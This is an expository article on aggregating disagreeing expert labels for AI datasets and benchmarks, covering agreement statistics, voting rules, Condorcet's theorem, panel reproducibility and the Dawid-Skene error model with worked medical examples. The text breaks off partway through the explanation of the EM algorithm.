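# Combining disagreeing expert judgements into labels: voting, statistical models, adjudication, discussion and Delphi rounds

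## Why experts disagree and how a combined label is judged

Developers of AI systems often rely on trained professionals to judge what the right answer is. For example, a radiologist marks an X-ray as showing a fracture, or a physician marks a chatbot's reply as wrong, and the developers use these labels to train or score a system. Any one expert can make a mistake, so projects commonly ask several to judge the same case, and they often disagree. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns their judgements into one label, or into one distribution over the possible labels. Some projects count votes. Others fit a statistical model of each expert's errors, send disputed cases to a senior colleague, have the experts discuss each case until they agree, or run Delphi rounds, in which experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own.

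In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a four-year-old's fever at home, and the reply runs to eight short sections, nearly all of them accurate. Three physicians separately judge whether the reply contains a medical error, and only one decides that it does. The reply is the *item* being judged, and the three physicians are the *panel*. Once the project settles on a label for the reply and treats that label as correct when scoring a model or a person, the label is part of the project's *reference standard*.

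Such disagreements are common. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected real chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and recruited medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers to mark errors section by section. Readers disagreed about 402 (23%) of the 1,741 sections that made a claim and had at least two readers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found almost the same share, 22.5%, in a large test set for which physicians grade chatbot replies against written criteria.

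Training and testing a classifier still usually require one label per item. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its output moves closer to a target, and the simplest target is a single answer. In testing, sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, so both require deciding first which items are truly positive. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that a study of diagnostic accuracy needs a correct final diagnosis for every subject, but that for most conditions no single error-free test exists, so a panel of experts takes the place of the test. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), for instance, three physicians marked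 a system's answers to questions about health records as correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict became the reference. An automated judge then matched that reference on 96.2% of items.

Recording the fever reply as "no error" makes it indistinguishable from a reply that all three physicians passed. If a model flags the reply, the flag is counted as a false alarm, even if the third physician was right. Borgohain and Mariathas make this complaint about medical benchmarks generally. With one label per item, a tester cannot tell a wrong answer from one that matches the minority's view.

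### Four sources of disagreement

The remedy depends on why the physicians split, which cannot be determined from the vote alone. At least four different causes can produce the same two-to-one vote.

Perhaps the fifth section tells the parent to repeat a dose of paracetamol every two hours, when the packet says four to six. One physician catches this and two miss it. That is a *slip*, an error the expert would correct once somebody pointed it out. Showing the passage to the other two quickly settles the matter, whereas a vote would label the section correct. Slips may be very common in long replies. Individual readers in Cecil and Freedman's study found only 21% of the erroneous sections identified using a reference that added rulings by medical experts, though the design cannot separate slips from real differences of opinion. More readers also help. *Improving reference standards for validation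 of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), which used panels of radiologists to read chest X-rays, calls such oversights a detection problem. For fractures, it recommends counting the finding as present if any one reader marks it, though a single over-eager reader can then decide the label.

In another version, all three physicians notice the same sentence, which tells the parent to call a doctor if the fever lasts five days. All three would have told the parent to call sooner. Two accept the advice anyway, but the third thinks the delay is long enough to make it wrong. They disagree about the *threshold* at which a flaw counts as an error, so pointing out the sentence again doesn't help. Setting the threshold in advance does, and Duggan and colleagues likewise advise projects to spell out their thresholds.

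*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) shows how far a written criterion can bring experts to agree. Researchers planted errors of 13 types in medical answers and asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether each error would change diagnosis or management. The pairs agreed on 81 of 117 cases (69.2%). Most of the disagreements involved four types: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and needless urgency. Without those four, agreement rose to 84%. The criterion worked well for a wrong dose but badly for errors that make the reader too sure of a treatment without changing it, so projects where those errors matter need a second criterion.

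Experts can also disagree about which *category* a fault belongs to. Suppose the reply cites a guideline that does not exist. All three physicians notice and disapprove, but one labels it a medical error and the other two call it a citation fault, which they treat as outside the question. Cecil and Freedman had this problem. They told the first readers that checking references was outside the task, but told the medical experts who reviewed disputed sections that an invented publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. The solution is to define the categories better or to let experts give more than one label.

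Some of these disagreements disappear when annotators look at them again. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic online comments reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases in which they accepted each other's labels as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment, and the annotators could usually see that the other reading was valid.

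Finally, the reply might contain no false statements but tell the parent to take the child to an emergency department that night. Two physicians think a chatbot should be cautious when advising a worried parent. The third works in a crowded emergency department and considers needless visits harmful in themselves. Here the experts differ in *professional aims or values*, and the third physician will still hold this view after hearing the other two's arguments. This is *legitimate dissent*, a judgement that differs from the panel's and that its holder can defend after seeing the same evidence and arguments. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes valid variation from labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as misread instructions.

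Researchers disagree about how to handle differing values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which sorts annotation problems into five sources, recommends clearer instructions and a refined labelling scheme where a label depends on personal values or beliefs. This will raise agreement, because whoever writes the instructions chooses a side and the physicians apply that choice. A project may be entitled to make that choice, provided it says so. Otherwise, it can select panel members whose values ought to count, or preserve the disagreement in the data.

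These four sources describe the experts, and some disagreement starts with the item. HealthBench carries tags, which physicians assigned in a separate process, for the kind of uncertainty each question involves. Borgohain and Mariathas compared them:

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Share of gradings on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
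| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, while missing information more than doubled the odds of a split. If nobody tells the physicians how long a child has had a fever, each will assume something, and adding the missing sentence is easier than correcting for those assumptions with any aggregation procedure. Still, the tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the authors found nothing else that explained much more. Some of the rest may come from individuals being inconsistent with themselves. The authors cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

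Sorting disagreements by source is therefore useful, though some cases may not fit. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) instead groups the sources into data, task and annotators. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. When physicians split two to one, the practical step is to ask the dissenting physician for a reason and record it with the vote.

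### Measuring how far experts agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of judgements that match. It is misleading when one answer is rare, because people who nearly always say "no error" will nearly always agree.

Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 replies. Both pass 88 of them, both flag 2, and they split on the remaining 10, with each flagging five that the other passes. Raw agreement is 90%. But each physician flags only 7 replies in all, and two people who flagged 7 at random would already agree on about 87. *Kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

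kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If half the replies had contained errors and the physicians had still split evenly on 10 replies, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify grading criteria, raw agreement was 80%, but chance alone would have produced 65%, so the same correction reduced the figure to about 0.43.

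*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers like it because it works with any number of experts, with items that some experts skipped, and with ordered scales. In the invented example, alpha is 0.24 and kappa is 0.23.

In Cecil and Freedman's data, raw agreement was high but agreement beyond chance was low. Their first readers produced 13,217 pairs of judgements on the same section. Both readers saw no error in 10,859 pairs, both saw one in 313, and they split in 2,045, so raw agreement was 85%. About one judgement in ten was "error", so random pairing would have produced disagreement in 18.2% of pairs. The observed figure was 15.5%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 1 − 15.5/18.2, or 0.15. When one reader marked an error, the other had also marked one only 23%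 of the time.

The rare answer can also be "no error". When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05, because nearly everything they saw contained an error and they agreed on "no error" for only two sections. With so few such cases alpha is unstable, and its confidence interval here ran from −0.12 to 0.27. Alpha can even fall below zero without much real disagreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.7% agreement and an alpha of −0.052 on a question to which the answer was almost never yes. A low alpha beside a high percentage is therefore a reason to look at the counts, and does not by itself prove that the experts are guessing. But if the rare answer is the one that matters, as it is with medical errors, the percentage is less informative than alpha.

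For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. If the physicians rate each reply from 1 to 5, the ICC in its usual form is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from the raters and noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 among clinicians rating language models. They compare it with the 2.4% of variation in HealthBench grades that comes from some physicians being stricter than others, which they also call an ICC. The comparison does not hold, because the first figure would rise if raters agreed more, while the second would rise if physicians differed more in strictness.

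Poor agreement is not inevitable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a rubric to rate 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each, and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. They had check-ins during the rating, though nobody knows whether these account for the high agreement.

### Three tests of a combined label

None of these statistics shows that a label is right. The strongest test is to compare the label with an *outside truth*, such as a biopsy result or the patient's later course, which can confirm or refute what the panel saw on the scan. For a chatbot's reply, the closest equivalent is a published source, which works very well for the dosing interval but less well elsewhere. Cecil and Freedman had professional fact-checkers look up evidence for disputed sections, and two fact-checkers agreed on just 67% of the sections they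 both checked. Fact-checkers and medical experts reached the same verdict 73% of the time, and their agreement was 0.18 on a version of kappa for comparing two groups. A project has little need for a panel when an outside truth is reliable and easy to obtain.

When the correct labels are unknown, a project can measure *reproducibility* instead. A second, independent panel follows the same procedure on the same items, and the project measures how closely the two sets of labels match. This catches labels that depend on who was on the panel, but not errors that both panels share. Even a procedure that labelled every reply "no error" would be fully reproducible. Similarly, if physicians tend to skim the fifth section of a long reply, two panels can both miss a wrong dose there and still agree perfectly.

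One can also judge labels by *their effect on a model* trained on them or tested against them. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on three intensive-care datasets to see how inconsistent labels affect the models trained on them. They observe that even highly experienced clinicians label the same case inconsistently because of bias, judgement and slips.

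Cecil and Freedman scored one error detector, a prompted version of GPT-5, against three reference standards made from the same chatbot replies. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that match errors marked in the reference, recall is the share of those marked errors that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Reference standard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first readers agreed | 2% | 83% | 4 |
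| The same, plus rulings by medical experts | 90% | 71% | 80 |
| The same, plus rulings by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% | 85 |

The first reference contains only six erroneous sections, so nearly every alarm counts as false, and a developer who had only that reference would have discarded the detector. The scores in the other two rows are somewhat too high, because the detector's own alarms helped to choose which sections the experts reviewed. Fresh runs that played no part in that choice scored lower. This test shows that the choice of label matters, but it cannot show which label is right, since a model also scores well against a reference that shares its mistakes.

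By these tests, agreement within a panel after discussion is weak evidence. Suppose the three physicians talk and all end up at "no error". The number of matching votes has gone from two to three, but the third vote is not independent, because the other two helped to produce it. The third physician may have heard a good argument or may have got tired. A procedure that continues until people agree will produce agreement whether or not the answer is correct. Written comments can sway experts too. Cecil and Freedman report that some medical experts found an error only after reading earlier readers' remarks, and they warn that a persuasive but mistaken remark could have the same effect. Duggan and colleagues provide the most direct check. Discussion settled 88% of the disagreements inside their panels within two rounds, but the alpha between the two panels afterwards ranged from 0.33 to 0.74,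 depending on the finding.

### What published projects report

Most published work in language processing does not appear to address these questions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gathered 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and used a language model to extract how each of 2,667 annotation tasks was run. Some tasks were for building datasets and others for rating model output. The counts below show how these tasks handled disagreement.

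| Way of resolving disagreement | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 593 (77.4%) | 1,437 (75.6%) |
| Majority vote | 108 (14.1%) | 228 (12.0%) |
| Discussion to consensus | 23 (3.0%) | 105 (5.5%) |
| Ruling by an expert | 14 (1.8%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| Third annotator | 8 (1.0%) | 27 (1.4%) |
| Disagreement kept as a distribution | 3 (0.4%) | 11 (0.6%) |
| Weighted vote | 3 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
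| Other or mixed | 14 (1.8%) | 49 (2.6%) |

"None" includes tasks with one annotator per item, where no disagreement could arise, and tasks where the scores were averaged, so it would be unfair to read the 76% as negligence. The extraction is also imperfect. On this question, the model matched the researchers' reference labels for 79.7% of tasks, with an alpha of 0.539, about as well as two people matched each other. The researchers found their papers by searching for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", so the sample favours papers that emphasise their annotation, which probably makes reporting look better than it is.

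With those allowances, practice barely changed in eight years. Of the 637 tasks with a stated method, 336, slightly more than half, used a majority vote. The next most common method was discussion to consensus, used in 128. For 938 tasks, about a third of the total, the papers do not give the number of people who judged each item.

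## Voting on independent judgements

In a vote, each expert judges the item without seeing anyone else's answer, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a label. The method is probably popular largely because the experts don't have to meet and a spreadsheet can count the votes. The choice of rule deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the same answers can produce opposite labels under different rules.

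### The rules, with ties and grades

Under a *majority* rule, an answer wins if more than half the panel gives it. When two physicians pass the fever reply and one flags it, the label is "no error". With two possible answers and an odd number of experts, there is always a majority, but with more answers there may not be. Suppose three of seven doctors diagnose pneumonia and the other four name four different conditions. No diagnosis has a majority, but pneumonia wins under a *plurality* rule, which picks the answer with the most votes.

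A *supermajority* rule requires more than a bare majority, such as four votes out of five. The project must then decide how to handle items on which neither answer reaches that threshold. Dropping them removes the hardest items, which left Cecil and Freedman's strictest reference with almost no errors to find.

A *quorum* rule instead labels an item positive if at least a fixed number of experts say "positive", and negative otherwise. The lowest possible quorum is one, which gives the "positive if any expert says so" rule, also known as *maximum sensitivity*. This rule deliberately favours "positive", whereas a majority rule treats the two answers equally.

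Panels with an even number of experts can tie, and so can any panel choosing among three or more answers. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, which pooled readers' choices among several skin diseases, broke ties at random. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* ordered tied diagnoses by the type of medical term, with disorders ahead of findings. To reduce missed errors, a project can also resolve every tie towards the more serious answer, or ask one more expert. Breaking ties at random is fair, but four equally accurate experts who vote independently are then right exactly as often as three, so the fourth vote is wasted.

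Ordered grades need different treatment, because a vote over separate categories ignores the order. Suppose five physicians rate the harm a reply could do from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and their ratings are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The plurality answer is 1, even though three of the five see at least moderate harm. The mean is 2.8 and the median, the middle rating, is 3. With an odd number of raters, taking the median applies majority rule to grades, because the median is 3 or higher exactly when most of the panel chose 3 or higher. The mean uses more of the information, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a single severe rating can shift it a lot while barely moving the median. With an even number of raters, the median can be a grade that nobody chose, such as 3 from ratings of 2 and 4, so the project needs a rounding rule.

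The project must also decide what the experts vote on, because this can change the majority label even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose three physicians each find one error in the fever reply, all in different sections. If they vote on each section separately, a majority passes every section, so the reply is labelled error-free. If they vote on whether the reply contains any error, all three say yes.

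### When a majority beats its members

The standard argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each expert picks it with probability p, and that the experts err independently. A majority of three is correct if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the one who is wrong, and each has probability p²(1 − p). So the probability that the majority is right is

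P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For experts who are right 80% of the time, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. With five experts, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are. There are five ways to choose one who is wrong and ten ways to choose two, so

P₅ = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

which gives 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or about 0.942. The table applies the same two formulas to weaker experts.

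| Chance that each expert is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Adding experts to a majority vote makes the label more accurate if each expert is right more than 50% of the time, though the improvement is slow if each is barely above 50%. If each is right less than 50% of the time, adding experts makes the label less accurate. Few trained professionals are wrong more often than right across a whole dataset, but the calculation applies to each item, and good experts can do badly on a misleading one. For example, if a shadow that looks like a fracture fools six out of ten radiologists, a panel of five is more likely to mislabel that image than a single radiologist is.

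A majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single reader when readers overlook most errors. Suppose three readers each catch 21% of errors, the rate in Cecil and Freedman's study. If they worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot, a majority would catch about 11% of the errors, roughly half as many as one reader. Counting a section as wrong when any of the three flagged it would catch about 51%.

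### Errors that experts share

Condorcet's calculation also assumes independence: given the right answer, one expert's mistake does not change the probability that another will make it. Experts rarely meet this assumption. Physicians in the same specialty learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and panelists judging a blurred image all see the same blur.

Shared errors reduce the accuracy gained by voting. Suppose three physicians each judge 80% of replies correctly, but all get the same 10% wrong because they learned the same outdated advice. Each must then be right on about 89% of the other replies to average 80% overall. A majority of the three is right on 96.6% of those other replies, or 86.9% of all replies, compared with 89.6% if every error were independent. With five physicians, the majority is right on 89.0% of all replies, compared with 94.2%. Adding more physicians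 who learned the same advice can never raise accuracy above 90%, because they all get the same 10% wrong.

The first few experts therefore provide most of the benefit. After that, a project gains more from an expert with different training than from another with the same training. A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every physician on the panel learned the outdated advice, they will all approve the replies that repeat it, and the votes will not show the problem.

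### Trading misses against false alarms

Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a label makes, and projects usually care about that. Suppose three radiologists read X-rays for fractures and, as before, err independently. Each has a sensitivity of 0.75, so misses a quarter of real fractures, and a specificity of 0.99, so raises a false alarm on one normal image in a hundred.

A majority vote detects a fracture only if at least two of the three see it, so the formula for P₃ gives a sensitivity of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 0.844. The same formula with 0.99 gives a specificity of 0.9997. Under "any positive", the panel misses a fracture only if all three miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.984. But a normal image gets the right label only if all three call it normal, so specificity falls to 0.99³, or about 0.970. The table applies these rates to 1,000 images,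 of which 50 have a fracture.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0.750 | 0.990 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Any of three | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.8 | 28.2 |
| Majority of three | 0.844 | 0.9997 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.422 | over 0.9999 | 28.9 | almost none |

The majority rule improves on one radiologist in both respects, and it makes the fewest errors in total. If a missed fracture is much worse than a false alarm, "any positive" may still be the better choice, even though over a third of its positive labels are wrong. A model that correctly labelled those 28 normal images as normal would be scored as missing 28 fractures. Neither rule is more accurate in general. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss, and the project should decide this before it sees the votes.

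*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that majority votes can miss findings that are difficult but critical. Sensitivity is likely to be lowest for these findings, and if it drops below one half, a majority vote misses more of them than a single reader does. The "any positive" rule also has limits. If all three radiologists tend to miss the same faint fractures, its sensitivity will fall well short of 0.984.

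Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' real, separate decisions on whether to recall a woman for further tests after a mammogram. They tried a majority rule, a quorum rule and a weighted quorum rule. Compared with single radiologists, all three rules recalled more of the patients who had cancer and fewer of those who did not. Pooling can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake at once, as the majority row of the table suggests, provided that the individual readers are good enough.

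### Pooled diagnoses checked against the truth

The best evidence on voting comes from studies in which researchers already know the diagnosis. They typically collect many doctors' separate answers to the same cases, use a computer to group the doctors, who never meet, then apply a rule for combining each group's answers and count how often the result is right. Because the answers come from real doctors, the results include whatever blind spots they share, which the textbook calculation leaves out.

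Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, asked when a group beats its best member, which is harder than beating the average member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a summary of the study, they used two existing datasets on breast and skin cancer, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They tested the majority rule and a rule that adopts the most confident doctor's answer. Groups beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the combined answer was worse than the best doctor's. This held for different group sizes and different levels of skill in the best member.

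A majority vote among three independent doctors can be less accurate than the best doctor alone. Suppose the best doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right with probability q. The vote overrules the best doctor only when both of the others disagree, which helps if the best doctor is wrong and hurts if the best doctor is right. The gain in accuracy is 0.1 × q² and the loss is 0.9 × (1 − q)², so voting beats the best doctor only if q is above 75%. If q is 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is below the best doctor's 90% but above the group's average of 70%.

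A project can only follow the best doctor if it knows who that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reached the same conclusion about similar skill for images of the lower spine, and recommends pooling readers when nobody knows how accurate each one is. Pooling more readers raised both sensitivity and specificity on X-rays and MRI scans. If a project has evidence of each reader's accuracy, it can weight the votes accordingly, as the statistical models in the next section do.

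Both of these studies used images and a small set of possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor can name any condition. It used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve. The 2,069 people who solved them each gave a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. An individual or a group counted as correct if a diagnosis intended by the case's author appeared in the top three.

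| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 62.5% |
| Group of two | about 75% |
| Group of five | about 80% |
| Group of nine | 85.6% |

When Barnett and colleagues counted only one diagnosis per person and one per group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points, so the gain doesn't come from groups submitting more guesses. It more likely comes from wrong answers being scattered. If four of nine doctors recognise the disease and the other five each suspect something different, the right answer wins easily without a majority. Voting benefits less from this on a yes-or-no question, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

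Weighting diagnoses by their rank also improved accuracy. Groups of nine ranked the correct diagnosis first in 70.3% of cases with the declining weights and in 62.3% when every diagnosis on a list counted equally. Combining diagnoses also made up for a lack of specialist knowledge. On 166 cases in their own fields, 54 individual specialists were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of doctors from outside the field were right 77.7% of the time.

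In this study, the correct diagnosis was the one the case's author intended, which is a less secure standard than a biopsy. One researcher scored all the answers by hand, after a trial in which two researchers agreed on whether a diagnosis matched with a kappa of 0.70. Almost 80% of the participants were trainees or students, and teaching cases may not resemble ordinary practice. However, *Automating hybrid collective intelligence* found the same pattern using software that matches medical terms instead of hand scoring. On 1,333 cases, pooling ten people's answers raised accuracy from 46% to 76%.

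Asking experts how confident they are takes only one extra question, but studies differ on how much the answers help. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, used answers from 260 general practitioners on nine written cases, and from 30 who examined 12 actors playing patients. Choosing the most popular diagnosis did substantially better than the average doctor, and larger groups did better still. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped only marginally. However, an abstract reproduced by MindBlog (2017) reports that when people search large images, averaging their confidence works better than a majority vote. In that task, only a minority have the relevant expertise, and it is a different minority each time. Similarly, a physician who spots a wrong dose may be one of the few who do, and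 is probably quite sure. Confidence may therefore be worth recording when the main risk is that most experts will overlook an error, though this evidence comes from visual search, not from reading text.

### The label depends on who sits on the panel

When no outside truth is available, researchers can check whether another panel would have voted the same way. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, allows this because eight radiologists labelled each of its 500 test images. The usual reference is the majority vote of five of them, and the model is compared with the other three.

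Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, examined how labels change when a different five radiologists make up the panel. Eight people can form 56 panels of five, and the researchers resampled panels to produce alternative sets of "gold" labels. Agreement exceeded 90% for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but it was low for pneumonia and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. For pneumonia and consolidation, whether an image counts as positive depends partly on which radiologists are on the panel.

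The test was also lenient, since any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members. Panels with nobody in common, like the two that Duggan and colleagues compared, would probably differ more. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the radiologists saw the images without the patients' histories.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, grouped the same data by the margin of the five radiologists' vote and measured how often the other three radiologists, who had no vote, matched the majority label. Each table cell gives the number of images and the average share of matches.

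| Finding | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 142 images, 66% | 196 images, 79% | 162 images, 98% |
| Lung opacity | 106 images, 62% | 125 images, 83% | 269 images, 96% |
| Support devices | 50 images, 67% | 105 images, 90% | 345 images, 98% |

A new radiologist will agree with a label about as often as the original voters did. If a label won three votes out of five, a new radiologist will accept it roughly 60% of the time, so a competent reader cannot score much higher than that on such images. Fewer than a third of the images had a unanimous label for an enlarged heart.

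Condorcet's formula shows that these labels can be unstable when experts are closely divided. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain image positive. A random panel of five would then label it positive by majority vote 68.3% of the time, so two separate panels would agree in only about 57% of cases, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. If 90% of radiologists would call the image positive, the two panels would agree in about 98% of cases.

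The level of agreement on an image affects comparisons between models and people. On the unanimous images of support devices, radiologists matched the label 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 matched it 72% of the time. On the images where the vote split three to two, the scores were 67% and 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to five. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that testers should report results separately for each level of agreement. Weak and strong readers score similarly on contested images, so a test set with enough of these images can make a poor model appear to match the experts. The unanimous images are easier, however, so a good score on them does not show that a model can handle difficult cases.

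### What a vote does to the minority

Testers can distinguish close votes from unanimous ones only if the project kept the vote counts. Voting also treats every dissent the same. When two of three physicians agree, the third's dissent counts equally whether that physician caught a wrong dose or objects to needless emergency visits.

A larger panel or a lower quorum can help in the wrong-dose case. The emergency-department case is different, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct and that the votes are evidence of which one. Suppose a third of all physicians share the dissenter's view that the chatbot should not send the child to hospital that night. They will form the majority on about 26% of randomly chosen panels of three, and those panels will give the reply the opposite label. The figure falls to 21% with five physicians and to almost nothing with a very large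 panel. A larger panel therefore makes the label more reproducible, but only because it more reliably excludes a view held by a third of the profession.

An "any positive" rule lets a minority who see an error decide the label, but not a minority who think a flagged reply is acceptable. Keeping the individual votes costs almost nothing, since the project has already paid for them, and lets someone else apply a different rule later. Projects can also train and test models on the vote shares, as the section on keeping disagreement in the labels explains.

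## Statistical models of each expert's errors

People running labelling projects rarely know how accurate each expert is, so they cannot simply give the more accurate ones more weight. An *annotator model* is a statistical model that estimates each expert's error rates and the likely true labels together, using only the experts' answers.

Most annotator models descend from the one proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) for patient records, which contain many judgements that nobody can check against a true answer. Dawid and Skene used data from five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, according to a review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988).

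### One hidden answer and a table of errors for each expert

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. It also assumes that each expert has a table of error rates that is the same for every item and, as in Condorcet's calculation, that the experts' errors are independent given the true label.

For a yes-or-no label, the table reduces to two numbers, the expert's sensitivity and specificity. For a four-point scale, it has four rows, one for each true grade, and each row gives the probabilities of the expert's four possible answers. Each row must add up to 1, so each expert's table has 12 free numbers. A full table is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it shows the direction of the errors. Someone who always grades one step too high is nearly always wrong but still very informative, because the model can correct that person's 3 to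 a 2.

If the error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the label. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies contain a medical error, and three physicians judge the fever reply. Physician A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. A says "error", and B and C say "none". The calculation compares how probable these three votes are under each possible truth:

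Reply has an error: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0152

Reply has no error: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0081

Given the votes, the posterior probability of an error is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0081), or about 65%. A's vote outweighs those of B and C because A raises a false alarm on only one sound reply in a hundred, whereas B and C each miss 40% of errors, so their failure to flag an error is weak evidence that the reply is sound.

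The label depends on knowing A's specificity to within one percentage point. If A raised two false alarms per hundred instead of one, the posterior would fall to 48% and the label would change to "no error".

### Learning the error rates without an answer key

In practice the project has to estimate the error rates from the votes. Write π(k) for the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, l) for the probability that expert j answers l when the truth is k. If yᵢⱼ is expert j's answer on item i, the probability of all the answers together, called the likelihood, is

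L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the votes on one item, summed over the possible true labels. For the fever reply, it is 0.0152 + 0.0081. L is the product of these probabilities over all the items, and fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that maximize L.

The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm estimates both the true labels and the error rates when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the labels and estimates the error rates by counting errors against that guess. It then uses those rates to update the labels with the calculation above, and repeats the two steps.

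Data from Walter and Irwig show how this works. Three experienced readers separately examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The first guess is the majority vote, which counts 76 men (4.5%) as having the condition. Reader 1 had said "no" for 11 of those 76, a miss rate of 14.5%, and "yes" for 23 of the other 1,616, a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The same counting gives starting rates for readers 2 and 3.

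In the *expectation step*, the algorithm uses these rates to calculate each man's probability of having the condition, as for the fever reply. A man marked only by reader 1 gets a probability of 10%. In the *maximisation step*, the algorithm counts again using these probabilities instead of firm labels, so this man counts as 0.10 of a case and 0.90 of a non-case. Prevalence rises to 4.7%. Reader 1's miss rate rises to 17%, because men marked only by reader 2 or only by reader 3 now count partly as cases that reader 1 missed.

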